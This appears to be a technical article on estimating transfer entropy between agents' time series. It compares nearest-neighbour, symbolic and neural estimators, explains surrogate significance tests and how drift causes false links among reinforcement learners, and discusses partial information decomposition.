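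KSG uses the same distance in all three counts, so many of the errors cancel and the average estimate for unrelated agents is close to zero. It assumes the density of points is roughly even within each neighbourhood. Exact ties, which are common in rounded data, break the method unless the analyst adds a tiny amount of noise. When agents change slowly, the nearest points may be adjacent moments in the record, and the analyst should exclude them.

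With many conditioning variables, even the nearest neighbours are fairly distant, and the estimate tends to shrink towards zero. In *TENDE*, Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant noise variables to two simulated systems until each had about 70 dimensions. From 10,000 samples, a nearest-neighbour program returned 0.00 nats where the true value was 0.13, and 0.02 where it was 0.42. An analyst may well notice when counting fails, because it finds influence everywhere, but a nearest-neighbour failure is easier to miss because it looks like a real absence of influence.

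### Rényi transfer entropy

Rényi entropy adds a parameter, $\alpha$, that controls how much weight rare events get:

$$H_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_x p(x)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the ordinary entropy is 0.469 bits, while the Rényi entropy is 0.678 bits at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.286 bits at $\alpha = 2$, because a smaller $\alpha$ gives the rare tails more weight. Rényi transfer entropy replaces the ordinary entropies in the definition of transfer entropy with Rényi entropies. People use it to try to find what drives extreme events, such as sudden moves in financial markets.

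*On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* tests a different nearest-neighbour formula, which estimates each of the four entropies separately. For a three-dimensional normal distribution, 1,000 samples were enough to estimate the entropy accurately with $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha$ below about 0.5, even a million were too few, because the estimate then depends on rare events, which are scarce in the record. Using one neighbour worked best when $\alpha$ was below 1, and larger numbers worked well when $\alpha$ was well above 1, so the common rule of using the square root of the sample size is a poor guide.

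The true value of Rényi transfer entropy can be negative when $\alpha$ is not 1, because knowing the source can raise uncertainty as measured by Rényi entropy. It therefore doesn't always measure an improvement in prediction. To reduce bias in the estimate, the study recommends the effective transfer entropy, which is the estimate minus the value obtained after shuffling the source. Shuffled copies are one kind of surrogate, and the same subtraction works for ordinary transfer entropy. The subtraction corrects the average but doesn't remove random scatter, so a positive result still needs a significance test.

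### Symbolic transfer entropy

The symbolic estimator replaces each short run of values with its rank order and counts the patterns. For example, the speeds 3.1, 4.7 and 3.9 become "lowest, highest, middle". The method suits sensors with unknown or slowly drifting scales, because stretching or shifting the values leaves their order unchanged.

The counting bias soon returns as patterns get longer. Patterns of three values have six possible orders, and patterns of four have 24. Successive patterns overlap, so each pattern of four can be followed by only four of the 24. Even so, with 4,000 samples and one pattern each for source and target, the bias is 0.30 bits for patterns of four, compared with 0.01 bits for patterns of three.

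Ranks also discard the size of each change, and the target may respond to that size. Andrews and colleagues tested two estimators on seven simulated systems and found a mean error of 55% for the symbolic one and 56% for the nearest-neighbour one. Both still identified the right lag more than 90% of the time, so they seem better at locating influence in time than at measuring it. Frequent ties, or a different result when the raw values are used, suggest that ranking has removed important information.

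### TREET

Neural estimators are designed to handle long histories and many variables without assuming a particular form of influence. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) trains two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One receives the target's history, and the other also receives the source's history. Each learns to give high scores to the target's real next values and low scores to values drawn at random.

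The training objective comes from a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_f \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big] \Big\}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of real next values, $Q$ is the distribution of random ones, and $f$ is the network's score. Subtracting the result for the target's history alone from the result for both histories gives the transfer entropy. Luxembourg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the record grows. However, their definition includes the source's value at the step being predicted, so a positive result may reflect dependence within a single time step.

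The main reported errors are for estimates of the capacity of a noisy communication channel whose noise depended partly on its own value 100 steps earlier. TREET was off by 5.0% with a memory of 130 steps and by 26.9% with a memory of 90, which was too short to reach that earlier value. An earlier recurrent network was off by 17.8% and 15.3%, respectively. These experiments could generate unlimited data, and training drew 100,000 new samples in each of up to 200 rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a fixed record of a few thousand steps.

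Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TREET on fixed records with its default settings. In the 70-dimensional tests with added noise variables, its average estimates ranged from −1.5 to −3.5 nats, although transfer entropy cannot be negative. TREET subtracts one network's output from another's, and each network can fall short of its maximum, so the difference can be too high or too low. Estimators of this type may also need exponentially more samples as the amount of information grows.

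### TENDE

Like ATEMPO, TENDE uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise. With and without the source's past, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy version of the target's next value would become more probable. If the source is irrelevant, the two scores agree. The transfer entropy is their squared difference, averaged over the data and summed over noise levels:

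$$T_{Y \to X} = \int \frac{g_\tau^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s_\tau(x \mid y, z) - s_\tau(x \mid z) \big\|^2\, d\tau$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the score at noise level $\tau$, and $g_\tau$ sets how fast the noise grows. The estimate cannot be negative, and errors common to both scores cancel. $z$ can include other agents' pasts as well as the target's.

With 10,000 samples of simple simulated pairs, TENDE's estimates were close to the true values. They were less accurate in the 70-dimensional tests. With added noise variables, its variants estimated 0.20 to 0.25 nats in the linear system where the true value was 0.13, and 0.05 to 0.07 where it was zero. Another test combined many independent copies of a nonlinear pair, for a true total of 14.5 nats. The best variant's estimate was 48% of this total with 10,000 samples and 75% with 50,000. The nearest-neighbour program's estimate was only 7% of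 the total even with 50,000.

The estimator TENDE does poorly on short records. Andrews and colleagues, who developed the rival estimator ATEMPO, measured a mean error of 16% for TENDE on their simulated systems. But when they refitted it on short windows to find a changing lag, it identified the correct lag only 11% of the time with 250 samples, 35% with 500 and 88% with 1,000. The nearest-neighbour method was correct 84% of the time with 250 samples.

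Computing time is another obstacle. Estimating transfer entropy in both directions for one pair of agents with 10,000 samples takes about 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The 190 pairs in a group of 20 would take about 63 hours, and repeating the estimate on 1,000 surrogates for a single pair would take two weeks.

Schreiber found more transfer from heart to breath in the sleeping patient, but the neural estimators TREET and TENDE both gave more from breath to heart. At most lags, TENDE's estimate for breath to heart was two to three times its estimate for heart to breath. The analyses used different history lengths and estimators, and the true value is unknown, so the agreement between TREET and TENDE doesn't settle the direction.

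### Which estimator to use

The sample sizes below are rough guides based on the bias calculations and the tests above.

| Data | Samples and conditioning set | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| A few discrete states | At least ten samples per combination of histories | Counting with Miller–Madow |
| Discrete states, one source and one target | Fewer than ten per combination | Reduced transfer entropy |
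| Continuous, roughly linear | Hundreds of samples, or a large conditioning set | Gaussian |
| Continuous, nonlinear | A thousand or more samples and a handful of past values | KSG |
| Continuous, with an unreliable scale | Thousands of samples and patterns of three values | Symbolic |
| Continuous, with dozens of variables | Tens of thousands of samples | TENDE |

For two-state agents and 4,000 steps, the first row allows about eight past values in total across the source, the target and the other agents. If the conditioning set is too large, shrinking it with greedy selection is usually better than switching to a more elaborate estimator. Conversations have far too many possible states to estimate probabilities by counting, so researchers get the probabilities from language models.

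The JIDT toolkit includes the counting, Gaussian, KSG and symbolic estimators. IDTxl uses the first three within its greedy search and can run KSG on a graphics processor, so it is more convenient for groups. TREET and TENDE require separate code.

Before trusting an estimator, an analyst can test it on simulated agents with a known transfer entropy, using the same number of steps, history lengths and conditioning set as the real analysis. Suitable test cases are the noisy copy from the first section for discrete data, with a true value of 0.531 bits, and a linear Gaussian pair for continuous data. Estimating transfer entropy in both directions shows whether the analysis can detect a real link and whether it produces a false positive where the true value is zero.

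## Testing whether a link is more than chance or drift

Transfer entropy estimates between unrelated agents are usually above zero, so an analyst needs to know how high they get by chance. The standard approach is to make many surrogates, which are altered copies of the data with no relation left between source and target, and see how often they give a value as high as the real data does.

### The surrogate test

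For one source and one target, the test works as follows:

1. For every time step, list the target's next state, the target's history, the source's history and any other values in the conditioning set.
2. Compute the transfer entropy.
3. Shuffle the source histories among the time steps, leaving everything else in place.
4. Compute the transfer entropy again with the same estimator and settings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $S$ surrogate values, and count how many are at least as high as the real one. Call that count $m$.

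The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{m+1}{S+1}$$

If 6 of 200 surrogates match or beat the real value, the p-value is 7/201, or 0.035. It estimates how often a value this high would occur if the null hypothesis were true and the source's past did not help to predict the target. Analysts commonly accept a link when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A test needs at least 19 surrogates to reach this level, and the real value must beat all 19 to give a p-value of 1/20 (Yuan and Shou, 2022, *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*).

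The added 1 counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many software tools leave it out, which makes p-values about $1/S$ too low and sometimes exactly zero. The number of surrogates affects precision. With 200 surrogates, a pair whose exact p-value is 0.05 will usually get a result between 0.02 and 0.08.

Lizier points out that surrogates must preserve the relation between the target's next state and its own history, which is why step 3 leaves the target unchanged. When each source history contains more than one value, those values must also be shuffled together as a unit. Suppose a source strictly alternates between 0 and 1. Its two-value histories are always 01 or 10, but shuffling the raw series would also create 00 and 11. The surrogates would then have four source histories instead of two and about three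 times the bias, so the test could miss a real link.

For discrete data, a formula can replace the shuffling. With many samples, estimates from unrelated agents follow a chi-squared distribution scaled by $1/(2T\ln 2)$, where $T$ is the number of samples. The chi-squared distribution has $(b_X-1)(b_Y-1)b_Z$ degrees of freedom, so the average estimate matches the bias formula from the previous section. For two coin-flippers with 4,000 steps and history lengths of 1, 5% of estimates exceed 0.0011 bits. The formula becomes less accurate when some states are rare.

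### Permutation, circular shift and blocks

There are several ways to rearrange the source. The table applies three of them to a source that chose 1 less often as time went on:

| Method | Source's choices | 1s in each half | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 1110 1000 | 3 and 1 | |
| Permutation | 0101 1010 | 2 and 2 | The total number of 1s |
| Circular shift by four steps | 1000 1110 | 1 and 3 | The total, and the order apart from the join |
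| Permutation within two blocks | 1011 0100 | 3 and 1 | The total in each block |

Permutation tests assume that every ordering of the source is equally likely, which is false for an agent whose behaviour changes slowly. When Yuan and Shou correlated unrelated simulated populations, permutation tests found a significant relationship in 30% to 92% of cases. The steps of a random walk are interchangeable, although its positions are not, so *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) uses permuted steps as a valid comparison.

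Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, which removes much of this problem in long records if enough of that past is included, but the problem can persist in short records. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* that standard tests for Granger causality could have false-positive rates of up to 100% when the series were autocorrelated.

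A circular shift moves the source series by some number of steps and wraps the end round to the beginning. This keeps the source's pattern over time, but it makes the first and last values neighbours. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) notes that the test is valid only if shifting the series leaves its statistical behaviour unchanged under the null hypothesis. A steadily declining series violates this condition because the shifted version jumps back up partway through.

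Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, avoid the join that a circular shift creates. They cut $r$ steps off each end of one series and slide the other past it, from $r$ steps early to $r$ steps late. Nearby shifts give nearly identical surrogates, so the usual p-value can be too low. They therefore compute the p-value as $B/(r+1)$, where $B$ counts the alignments, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. They proved that this keeps false positives at or below the chosen rate if the shifted series is stationary. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) gives an equivalent test. With $r = 19$, the real alignment must beat all 38 others to be significant at the 5% level. The null hypothesis is that the two series are independent, so influence from the target to the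 source also violates it. Yuan and Shou therefore advise against using such tests for Granger causality, and the same objection applies to transfer entropy.

Conditional transfer entropy has a narrower null hypothesis, which allows the source to be related to the conditioning variables. In the common-driver example, where $A$ and $B$ both copy $D$, shuffling $A$ over the whole record destroys its relation to $D$ as well as any relation to $B$. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations*, a study of gun purchases, instead shuffles the source only among time steps where the target and the conditioning variables have the same values. For continuous data, *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) swaps source values between moments with similar conditioning values.

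The choice of surrogate method can change the conclusion. In simulated nerve signals from *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, time-shifted surrogates had much lower transfer entropy than the original data even though the source had no influence on the target, so comparing the two would have produced many false links. Surrogates made by local shuffling had transfer entropy close to that of the original data. But local shuffling needs repeated or similar conditioning states. If every combination of conditioning values occurs only once, there is nothing to exchange, and every surrogate is identical to the real data.

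### Testing many pairs

A group of 20 agents has $20 \times 19 = 380$ directed pairs. If no agent influences another, testing each pair at the 5% level will still produce about 19 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/380 = 1/7{,}600$ here. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(S+1)$, so each pair needs at least 7,599 surrogates, or about 2.9 million calculations for the group. With that minimum, a link is significant only if its real value exceeds every surrogate value. Without the added 1, any pair whose real value exceeds all its surrogate values would get a p-value of zero and pass any correction. With 200 surrogates per pair, this would happen by chance to about two unrelated pairs.

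The maximum statistic needs far fewer surrogates. Suppose an analyst is looking for the sources of one target among 19 candidates. In each round, the analyst shuffles all 19, computes their transfer entropies to the target and keeps only the largest. The analyst then compares the best real candidate with these maxima. If it scores 0.009 bits and 3 of 99 maxima are at least that high, its p-value is 4/100. The method works because at least one unrelated candidate exceeds a threshold exactly when the largest unrelated value does.

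Novelli and colleagues show that, for independent candidates with the same chance distribution, a 5% test on the maximum gives each of $n$ candidates a false-positive rate of

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{1/n}$$

For 19 candidates, this threshold is 0.270%, slightly less strict than Bonferroni's 0.263%. The test needs at least 19 surrogates per candidate regardless of the number of candidates, though more surrogates give a steadier result. Applying the maximum to all 380 pairs with 999 surrogates each takes about 380,000 calculations. Candidates with more possible states have higher chance values, which can dominate the maximum and hide weaker links elsewhere. Rescaling each candidate's values by its own surrogates reduces this problem.

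Novelli and colleagues control errors separately for each target, so at the 5% level about one of 20 unconnected targets would get a false source. They finally test all the selected sources together, which gives one p-value per target. The IDTxl toolkit can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false, across targets. This approach finds more real links than a correction over every pair in the network, but it may drop a fairly strong link into a target with little total input while keeping a weaker link into another. On simulated networks with no links, the false-positive rate matched the chosen level for every network size.

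An analyst who tests pairs directly can also control the false discovery rate, usually by sorting the p-values and comparing the $i$th smallest with $0.05i/380$, where 380 is the number of pairs tested. If 40 pairs have higher transfer entropy than all their surrogates, the threshold for the 40th is 1/190, so 189 surrogates per pair are enough for all 40 to pass.

### Learners that never met

All these corrections assume that the surrogates show what chance would produce. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Nikolaos Papadopoulos and Konstantinos Psannis tested this assumption on agents that could not have influenced each other.

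The agents were reinforcement learners, programs that learn from the payoffs of their actions. They played two games. In the public goods game, a social dilemma, each player decided every round whether to contribute to a shared pot, seeing only how many had contributed in the previous round. In the coordination game, agents moved along a corridor, and their payoff depended on how many arrived together.

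Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. Learners began by choosing entirely at random to explore. The chance of a random action then fell by 0.05% of its current value per round until it reached 2% at round 7,823. This common training method makes an agent's behaviour change over time even when nothing influences it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds (starting numbers for the random number generator). For each seed, they trained agents in six separate runs and formed 20 directed pairs, each with its source and target from different runs. This gave 2,000 pairs per game in which the true influence was zero. They estimated lag-1 transfer entropy by counting and used 200 permutation surrogates per pair. With that many surrogates, a 5% threshold has an actual false-positive rate of 10/201, or 4.98%.

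The test reported influence in 100% of pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game. In the social dilemma, it found false links in 99.5% of pairs over the first 4,000 rounds but in 3.05% over the last 4,000, so the length of the record does not explain the high rate.

Ignoring links with small transfer entropy would not have solved the problem of false links. In a sample of 400 social-dilemma pairs, the false links had a median transfer entropy of 0.012 bits and a maximum of 0.018 bits. A cut-off high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links in a group of agents that did play together.

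### Why drifting agents are statistically dependent

Drift can make two unconnected agents look linked. Suppose each agent chooses 1 on 50% of steps in the first half of training and 10% in the second. When the source chooses 1, there is an 83% chance that the step comes from the first half, when the target also chooses 1 more often. The target's next choice is therefore 1 after 43% of those steps, compared with 24% of the steps on which the source chooses 0.

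The target's last choice is also a clue to how far training has progressed, but an imperfect one, so the source's choice adds information. With history lengths of 1, the transfer entropy is 0.021 bits in each direction, about 19 times the 5% threshold for 4,000 steps. An observer who did not know how far training had progressed could therefore predict one agent slightly better by watching the other.

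The series are therefore statistically dependent, and the test correctly rejects independence, but this is not evidence that the agents interacted. Permutation spreads the source's early choices over the whole record, so they no longer indicate training time. The surrogates then have almost no transfer entropy, and the real pair stands out. In the example, shuffling the source separately within each half would leave the surrogates with a transfer entropy of about 0.021 bits, so the real value would look ordinary.

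Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed that drift alone could produce a positive test, using random sequences of 0s and 1s with no agents or game. When the probability of a 1 fell from 50% to about 2%, all 2,000 pairs tested positive. When the probability stayed constant at the same overall average, 5.8% did. Pairs that drifted in opposite directions and pairs of learners with different exploration schedules also always tested positive. When the learners' exploration did not decline, 23.5% of pairs still tested positive, probably because learning itself changes behaviour.

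Adding one or two drifting agents from other runs to the conditioning set did not help either, and all 2,000 pairs remained significant. Another agent's latest action is also only a rough clue to training time.

### Comparing the remedies

The researchers tried four remedies. One was to drop the training transient, the early period of rapid change, and analyse only rounds 8,000 to 12,000. Another was to replace permutation with a circular shift. The other two split training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffle the source only inside each block. Within-block permutation leaves the transfer entropy formula unchanged, while conditioning on training time adds the block number to the conditioning set.

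They then repeated the three more successful remedies in a harder version of the social dilemma. The original runs for the unconnected pairs had one learner playing against an agent that never contributed, while the harder version had four learners. The table gives the percentage of unconnected pairs that tested positive:

| Method | Social dilemma, one learner | Coordination game, four learners | Social dilemma, four learners |
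|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation over the full record | 100 | 99.95 | Not tested |
| Circular shift | 100 | 98.2 | Not tested |
| Dropping the transient | 3.05 | 11.8 | 8.20 |
| Conditioning on training time | 5.05 | 8.55 | 20.25 |
| Within-block permutation | 5.25 | 5.50 | 9.80 |

Circular shifts, like permutation, fail because they break the match between the two agents' stages of training. Dropping the initial transient works only if the agents have settled by the cutoff. In the original social dilemma, 95.7% of late records passed a stationarity test, compared with only 56.8% in the coordination game and 43.7% in the four-learner social dilemma.

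Of the three remedies, only within-block permutation brought the false-positive rate close to the intended 5% in both original games. None did so in the four-learner social dilemma. Dropping the transient gave the lowest rate there, but the difference from within-block permutation was not statistically significant. The researchers did not establish why the four learners' behaviour kept changing, though the learners might still have been adapting to one another.

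The blocks must be short enough for behaviour to stay roughly constant inside each one. With only four blocks, 78% of pairs in the original social dilemma still tested positive. With 16 to 256 blocks, the rate was between 2% and 5.5% in smaller tests of 200 pairs each, so the exact number of blocks within that range matters little when drift is slow. In artificial sequences with fast drift, however, within-block permutation still gave false links in 31.75% of pairs.

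An analyst with many runs can also use the ensemble estimator, which compares the runs at the same moment of training. *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* describes surrogates for this estimator that are made by exchanging whole repetitions, so each series keeps its trend. With this method, Papadopoulos and Psannis found 1 false link in 30 tests in the social dilemma and 2 in 30 in the coordination game. These numbers are too small to show that the method is better than within-block permutation, and each test required 30 to 50 runs.

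Taking differences between successive actions also reduced false links in the social dilemma, to 5%, but it measures influence between changes in action rather than between the actions themselves. None of the tested remedies is reliable for a single record with fast drift of unknown origin.

### Can the corrected tests find real links?

A test that never reports a link would have no false positives, so the researchers also added real links to the unconnected pairs. At each step, they replaced the target's action with the source's previous action with a fixed probability. The table gives the percentage of 200 social-dilemma pairs in which each method found a link:

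| Chance of copying | Dropping the transient | Conditioning on training time | Within-block permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 15.5 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| 2% | 26.5 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| 4% | 48.5 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| 8% | 82.0 | 98.0 | 100 |

Ordinary permutation over the full record gave 100% in every row, including the first, so its positive results contained no information.

Within-block permutation was also more sensitive than conditioning in the coordination game. When the chance of copying was 4%, it found 89% of links, while conditioning found 61%. Conditioning on 32 blocks leaves fewer samples for each combination of states, which probably explains much of the difference. Dropping the transient discards two thirds of the record, and the agents' actions vary less in the rest. Every method found fewer than half the links when the chance of copying was 2% and transfer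 entropy was about 0.0004 bits. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a subtle influence is absent.

### Mediator or shared input

The researchers also tested a group of two learners and three fixed-rule agents that did play the social dilemma together. One fixed-rule agent copied the majority's last choice, and the other two never changed their action. The learners and the majority-follower form six directed pairs, which gives 600 links across the 100 seeds. Using only the late rounds, the test detected 593 of them.

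These links are hard to interpret because every player saw the same public signal, the number of contributors in the last round. The signal is a mediator, since one agent's choice changes the count and the others respond to it. But it is also a shared input that could act as a common driver, so the test could be detecting either effect.

To separate these explanations, Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored the signal. These "drifters" contributed at random, with a probability that declined on the same schedule as the learners' exploration. Drifters could influence learners through the count, but learners could not influence them. The signal also could not act as a shared input to drifters and learners, because drifters did not respond to it.

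In a game with three drifters and two learners, ordinary permutation found false influence from learner to drifter in 93.83% of pairs. Dropping the transient reduced this to 5.67%, and within-block permutation reduced it to 5.50%. In the other direction, where influence was possible, links were found in 57.50% of pairs after dropping the transient and in 43.17% with within-block permutation. The difference between the directions is evidence that the signal carried influence from drifters to learners.

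Within-block permutation found fewer of these links than dropping the transient did, the reverse of the result for copied actions. The researchers attribute this to the drifters' slow decline. Shuffling within blocks preserves slow changes in the source, so the surrogates retain any influence carried by those changes and the real value exceeds them by less. If influence is likely to act slowly, dropping the transient may be the better choice, provided the agents have settled afterwards.

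## Redundant and synergistic influence

A significant link shows that the source's past helps predict the target's next state. It doesn't show whether the source's past is useful by itself or only in combination with the target's own past or another agent's. Conditioning mixes these two kinds of information, so it lowers some transfer entropies and raises others.

### What conditioning removes and adds

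Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, explain this with partial information decomposition, a method they had introduced the year before. It splits what two sources, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, tell us about an outcome $X$ into four parts. Redundancy, $R$, is information that either source gives alone. Each source may also give unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, and synergy, $S$, is information available only from both together:

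$$I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$$I(X;Y_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X;Y_2) = R + U_2$$

Subtracting what $Y_2$ gives from the total leaves the conditional mutual information:

$$I(X;Y_1 \mid Y_2) = U_1 + S$$

For transfer entropy, $Y_1$ is the source's past, $Y_2$ is the target's own past and $X$ is the target's next state. Conditioning on $Y_2$ removes the redundancy between the two pasts and adds their synergy, so transfer entropy is the source's unique information plus that synergy.

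In the common-driver example, conditioning on $A$ lowered the link from $D$ to $B$ by 0.531 bits. All of that reduction was redundancy. $A$ adds no information about $B$ once $D$ is known, so the unique information from $A$ and the synergy are both zero.

The change caused by conditioning is always $S - R$. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, calls this the net synergy. It can be calculated from ordinary mutual informations alone, whereas calculating $S$ or $R$ separately requires a further definition.

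### Two exclusive-or examples

In *Information Flows?*, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield use two small systems to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information.

If a target switches state after a fair coin lands heads and keeps its state after tails, the transfer entropy from the coin to the target is 1 bit, although neither the coin's past nor the target's past alone predicts the target's next state. An analyst who started with the coin's past and then added the target's would credit the whole bit to the target's past. All of the information is synergistic, so the analyst would credit it to whichever past they added second.

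In the synergistic example, a third agent shows whether two other agents' coins differ. The apparent transfer entropy from each coin to the third agent is 0, but the transfer entropy conditional on the other coin is 1 bit. The two conditional values add up to 2 bits, although the third agent has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield define information flow as information currently in the target that was caused solely by the source's past. By this definition, no information flows from any of the coins. Transfer entropy overstates the flow from the coin that switches the target and does not detect the influence of the paired coins. Conditional transfer entropy detects that influence but counts the same bit once for each coin.

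They also object to drawing the results as a network of arrows between pairs. A graph of apparent values would leave the three agents in the second system unconnected. A graph of conditional values has two arrows of 1 bit each, but so does the graph for a four-state target that records both coins, even though each coin is informative alone in that system. The critics suggest a hypergraph, in which one link can join three or more agents.

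### Does the critique succeed?

The critics accept that transfer entropy measures a reduction in uncertainty. Barrett interprets the Gaussian version similarly, as the predictive power of the source's past alone plus its predictive power when combined with the target's past. Transfer entropy can be defended as a correct measure of predictive gain for an observer with a particular set of information.

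Betting on the target's next state is a simple way to check these values. In the switching system, someone who sees only the target wins half the time, while someone who also sees the coin always wins. The coin therefore provides 1 bit of information, which equals the transfer entropy. In the paired-coin system, seeing one coin provides no information about the next state, and then seeing the other provides 1 bit, so the apparent and conditional transfer entropies are also correct.

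The defence fails if an analyst treats transfer entropy values as amounts of information moving along a network's arrows, because the paired coins would then send a total of 2 bits to a target that can hold only 1. The critique's objections to weighted networks and to the word "transfer" are therefore convincing.

But its definition of flow is a poor test of influence. A lamp on a staircase with a switch at each end is also an exclusive-or system. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. But if the switch positions are random, you can't tell from one position alone whether the lamp is on, so by this definition no information flows from either switch.

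### Synergy without a joint mechanism

Exclusive-or systems are unusual, but conditioning can also raise transfer entropy when the sources simply add, as it did for the target that adds two coins. Barrett gives a Gaussian example. Suppose the target's next value is the sum of two independent sources and noise, each with a variance of 1. The target's variance is 3. Knowing one source reduces it to 2, and knowing both reduces it to 1. The apparent transfer entropy from either source is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(3/2) = 0.29$ bits, and the transfer entropy conditional on the other source is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits.

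Each source removes the same amount of variance in either order. The conditional value is higher because transfer entropy depends on the ratio of variances, and reducing the variance from 2 to 1 is a larger proportional change than reducing it from 3 to 2. An analyst who leaves out the second source treats its effect as additional noise.

*On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* found the same pattern in simulations of two independent sources that add to a target with different strengths. Conditioning on the other source raised the transfer entropy from about 0.05 to 0.13 bits for the weaker source and from about 0.47 to 0.55 bits for the stronger one. The two increases are equal, as the chain rule requires. The higher values matched those from simulations in which each source acted alone, so here conditioning recovered the true strength of both links.

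### Why no decomposition is agreed

Reporting only the unique information to avoid these problems requires choosing a definition for one of the parts, because the decomposition has three equations and four unknowns. The choice doesn't affect the results in the exclusive-or examples, where the zeros determine every part as long as none can be negative, but it does in most systems.

Williams and Beer calculate redundancy by comparing how much information each source provides about each possible outcome, taking the smaller amount, and averaging over outcomes. For the four-state target that records the results of two independent coin flips, this gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Many people would instead say that each coin provides 1 bit of unique information.

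Barrett showed that, for Gaussian variables with a single target variable, several definitions make redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. This agreement doesn't guarantee a sensible split. In the additive example, the definitions give 0.29 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information from either source, even though the sources are independent and equally influential.

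Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, used the same definition to study two random walkers joined by a spring. They measured how much information the walkers' present positions provide about both future positions. With no spring, half of this information was synergy. Strengthening the spring lowered synergy's share because the walkers' positions became more alike. When the researchers instead started the walkers from a maximally random state, which removed the correlation between them, synergy's share rose with the strength of the spring, at least over short times. High synergy in passively recorded data is therefore weak evidence of a joint mechanism.

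A better definition cannot solve everything. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

- No part is ever negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- The redundant information about two targets equals the redundant information about one, plus that about the other once the first is known.

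Ordinary mutual information has the equivalent of all three. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows a further difficulty with three or more sources, where two systems can have identical parts under the standard type of decomposition but different total information.

### State-dependent and state-independent transfer

Williams and Beer call the unique part of transfer entropy state-independent, because it doesn't depend on the target's present state. They call the synergistic part state-dependent.

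Suppose the source is a fair coin. The target copies it when the target is at 0 and chooses at random when it is at 1. The transfer entropy is 0.5 bits, because the coin determines the next state half the time. The coin alone predicts the target's next state correctly 75% of the time, so the state-independent part is $1 - h(0.25) = 0.189$ bits. The other 0.311 bits are state-dependent. The target's own past gives no information by itself, so redundancy is zero and the split doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined.

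A controller can use state-independent influence to steer the target without observing it. Engineers call this open-loop control. In the switching system, the controller must first check the target's present state to know whether heads or tails will produce the desired result.

Williams and Beer also reanalysed Schreiber's recording of the sleeping patient. Using their own definition of redundancy, they found that the state-independent part of the transfer entropy was consistent with zero in both directions between heart and breath. The heart's influence on breathing was strongest when chest volume was low, somewhat weaker when it was high, and weakest near the average. When they added blood oxygen as a second source, they found that it gave essentially no unique information about breathing, so the heart rate could account for all of blood oxygen's apparent influence. They note that only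 an intervention can show which of two redundant sources is responsible.

### Intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow

*Modes of Information Flow* borrows a different approach from cryptography. Imagine that the source's past and the target's next state belong to two people who want to agree on a secret key, while an eavesdropper knows the target's past. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which they can create a key that the eavesdropper cannot work out. This rate is hard to compute, so the method uses an upper limit called the intrinsic mutual information:

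$$I(X_{n+1};Y_n \downarrow X_n) = \min_{p(\bar{x} \mid x)} I(X_{n+1};Y_n \mid \bar{X}_n)$$

$\bar{X}_n$ is a blurred version of the target's present state, and the minimum runs over every possible way of blurring it. The expression equals transfer entropy with no blurring and time-delayed mutual information with complete blurring, so the intrinsic value can never exceed either one. Shared flow is time-delayed mutual information minus the intrinsic value, and synergistic flow is transfer entropy minus the intrinsic value.

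The table applies these formulas to earlier examples, with history lengths of 1 and all values in bits:

| Link | Time-delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Intrinsic | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader to follower | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Follower to leader | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Coin to target that copies only at 0 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.311 |
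| Coin to target that switches after heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These modes resemble the parts of a partial information decomposition, but they don't have to add up to the total information from both pasts. Intrinsic mutual information also doesn't meet the requirements for unique information in that framework.

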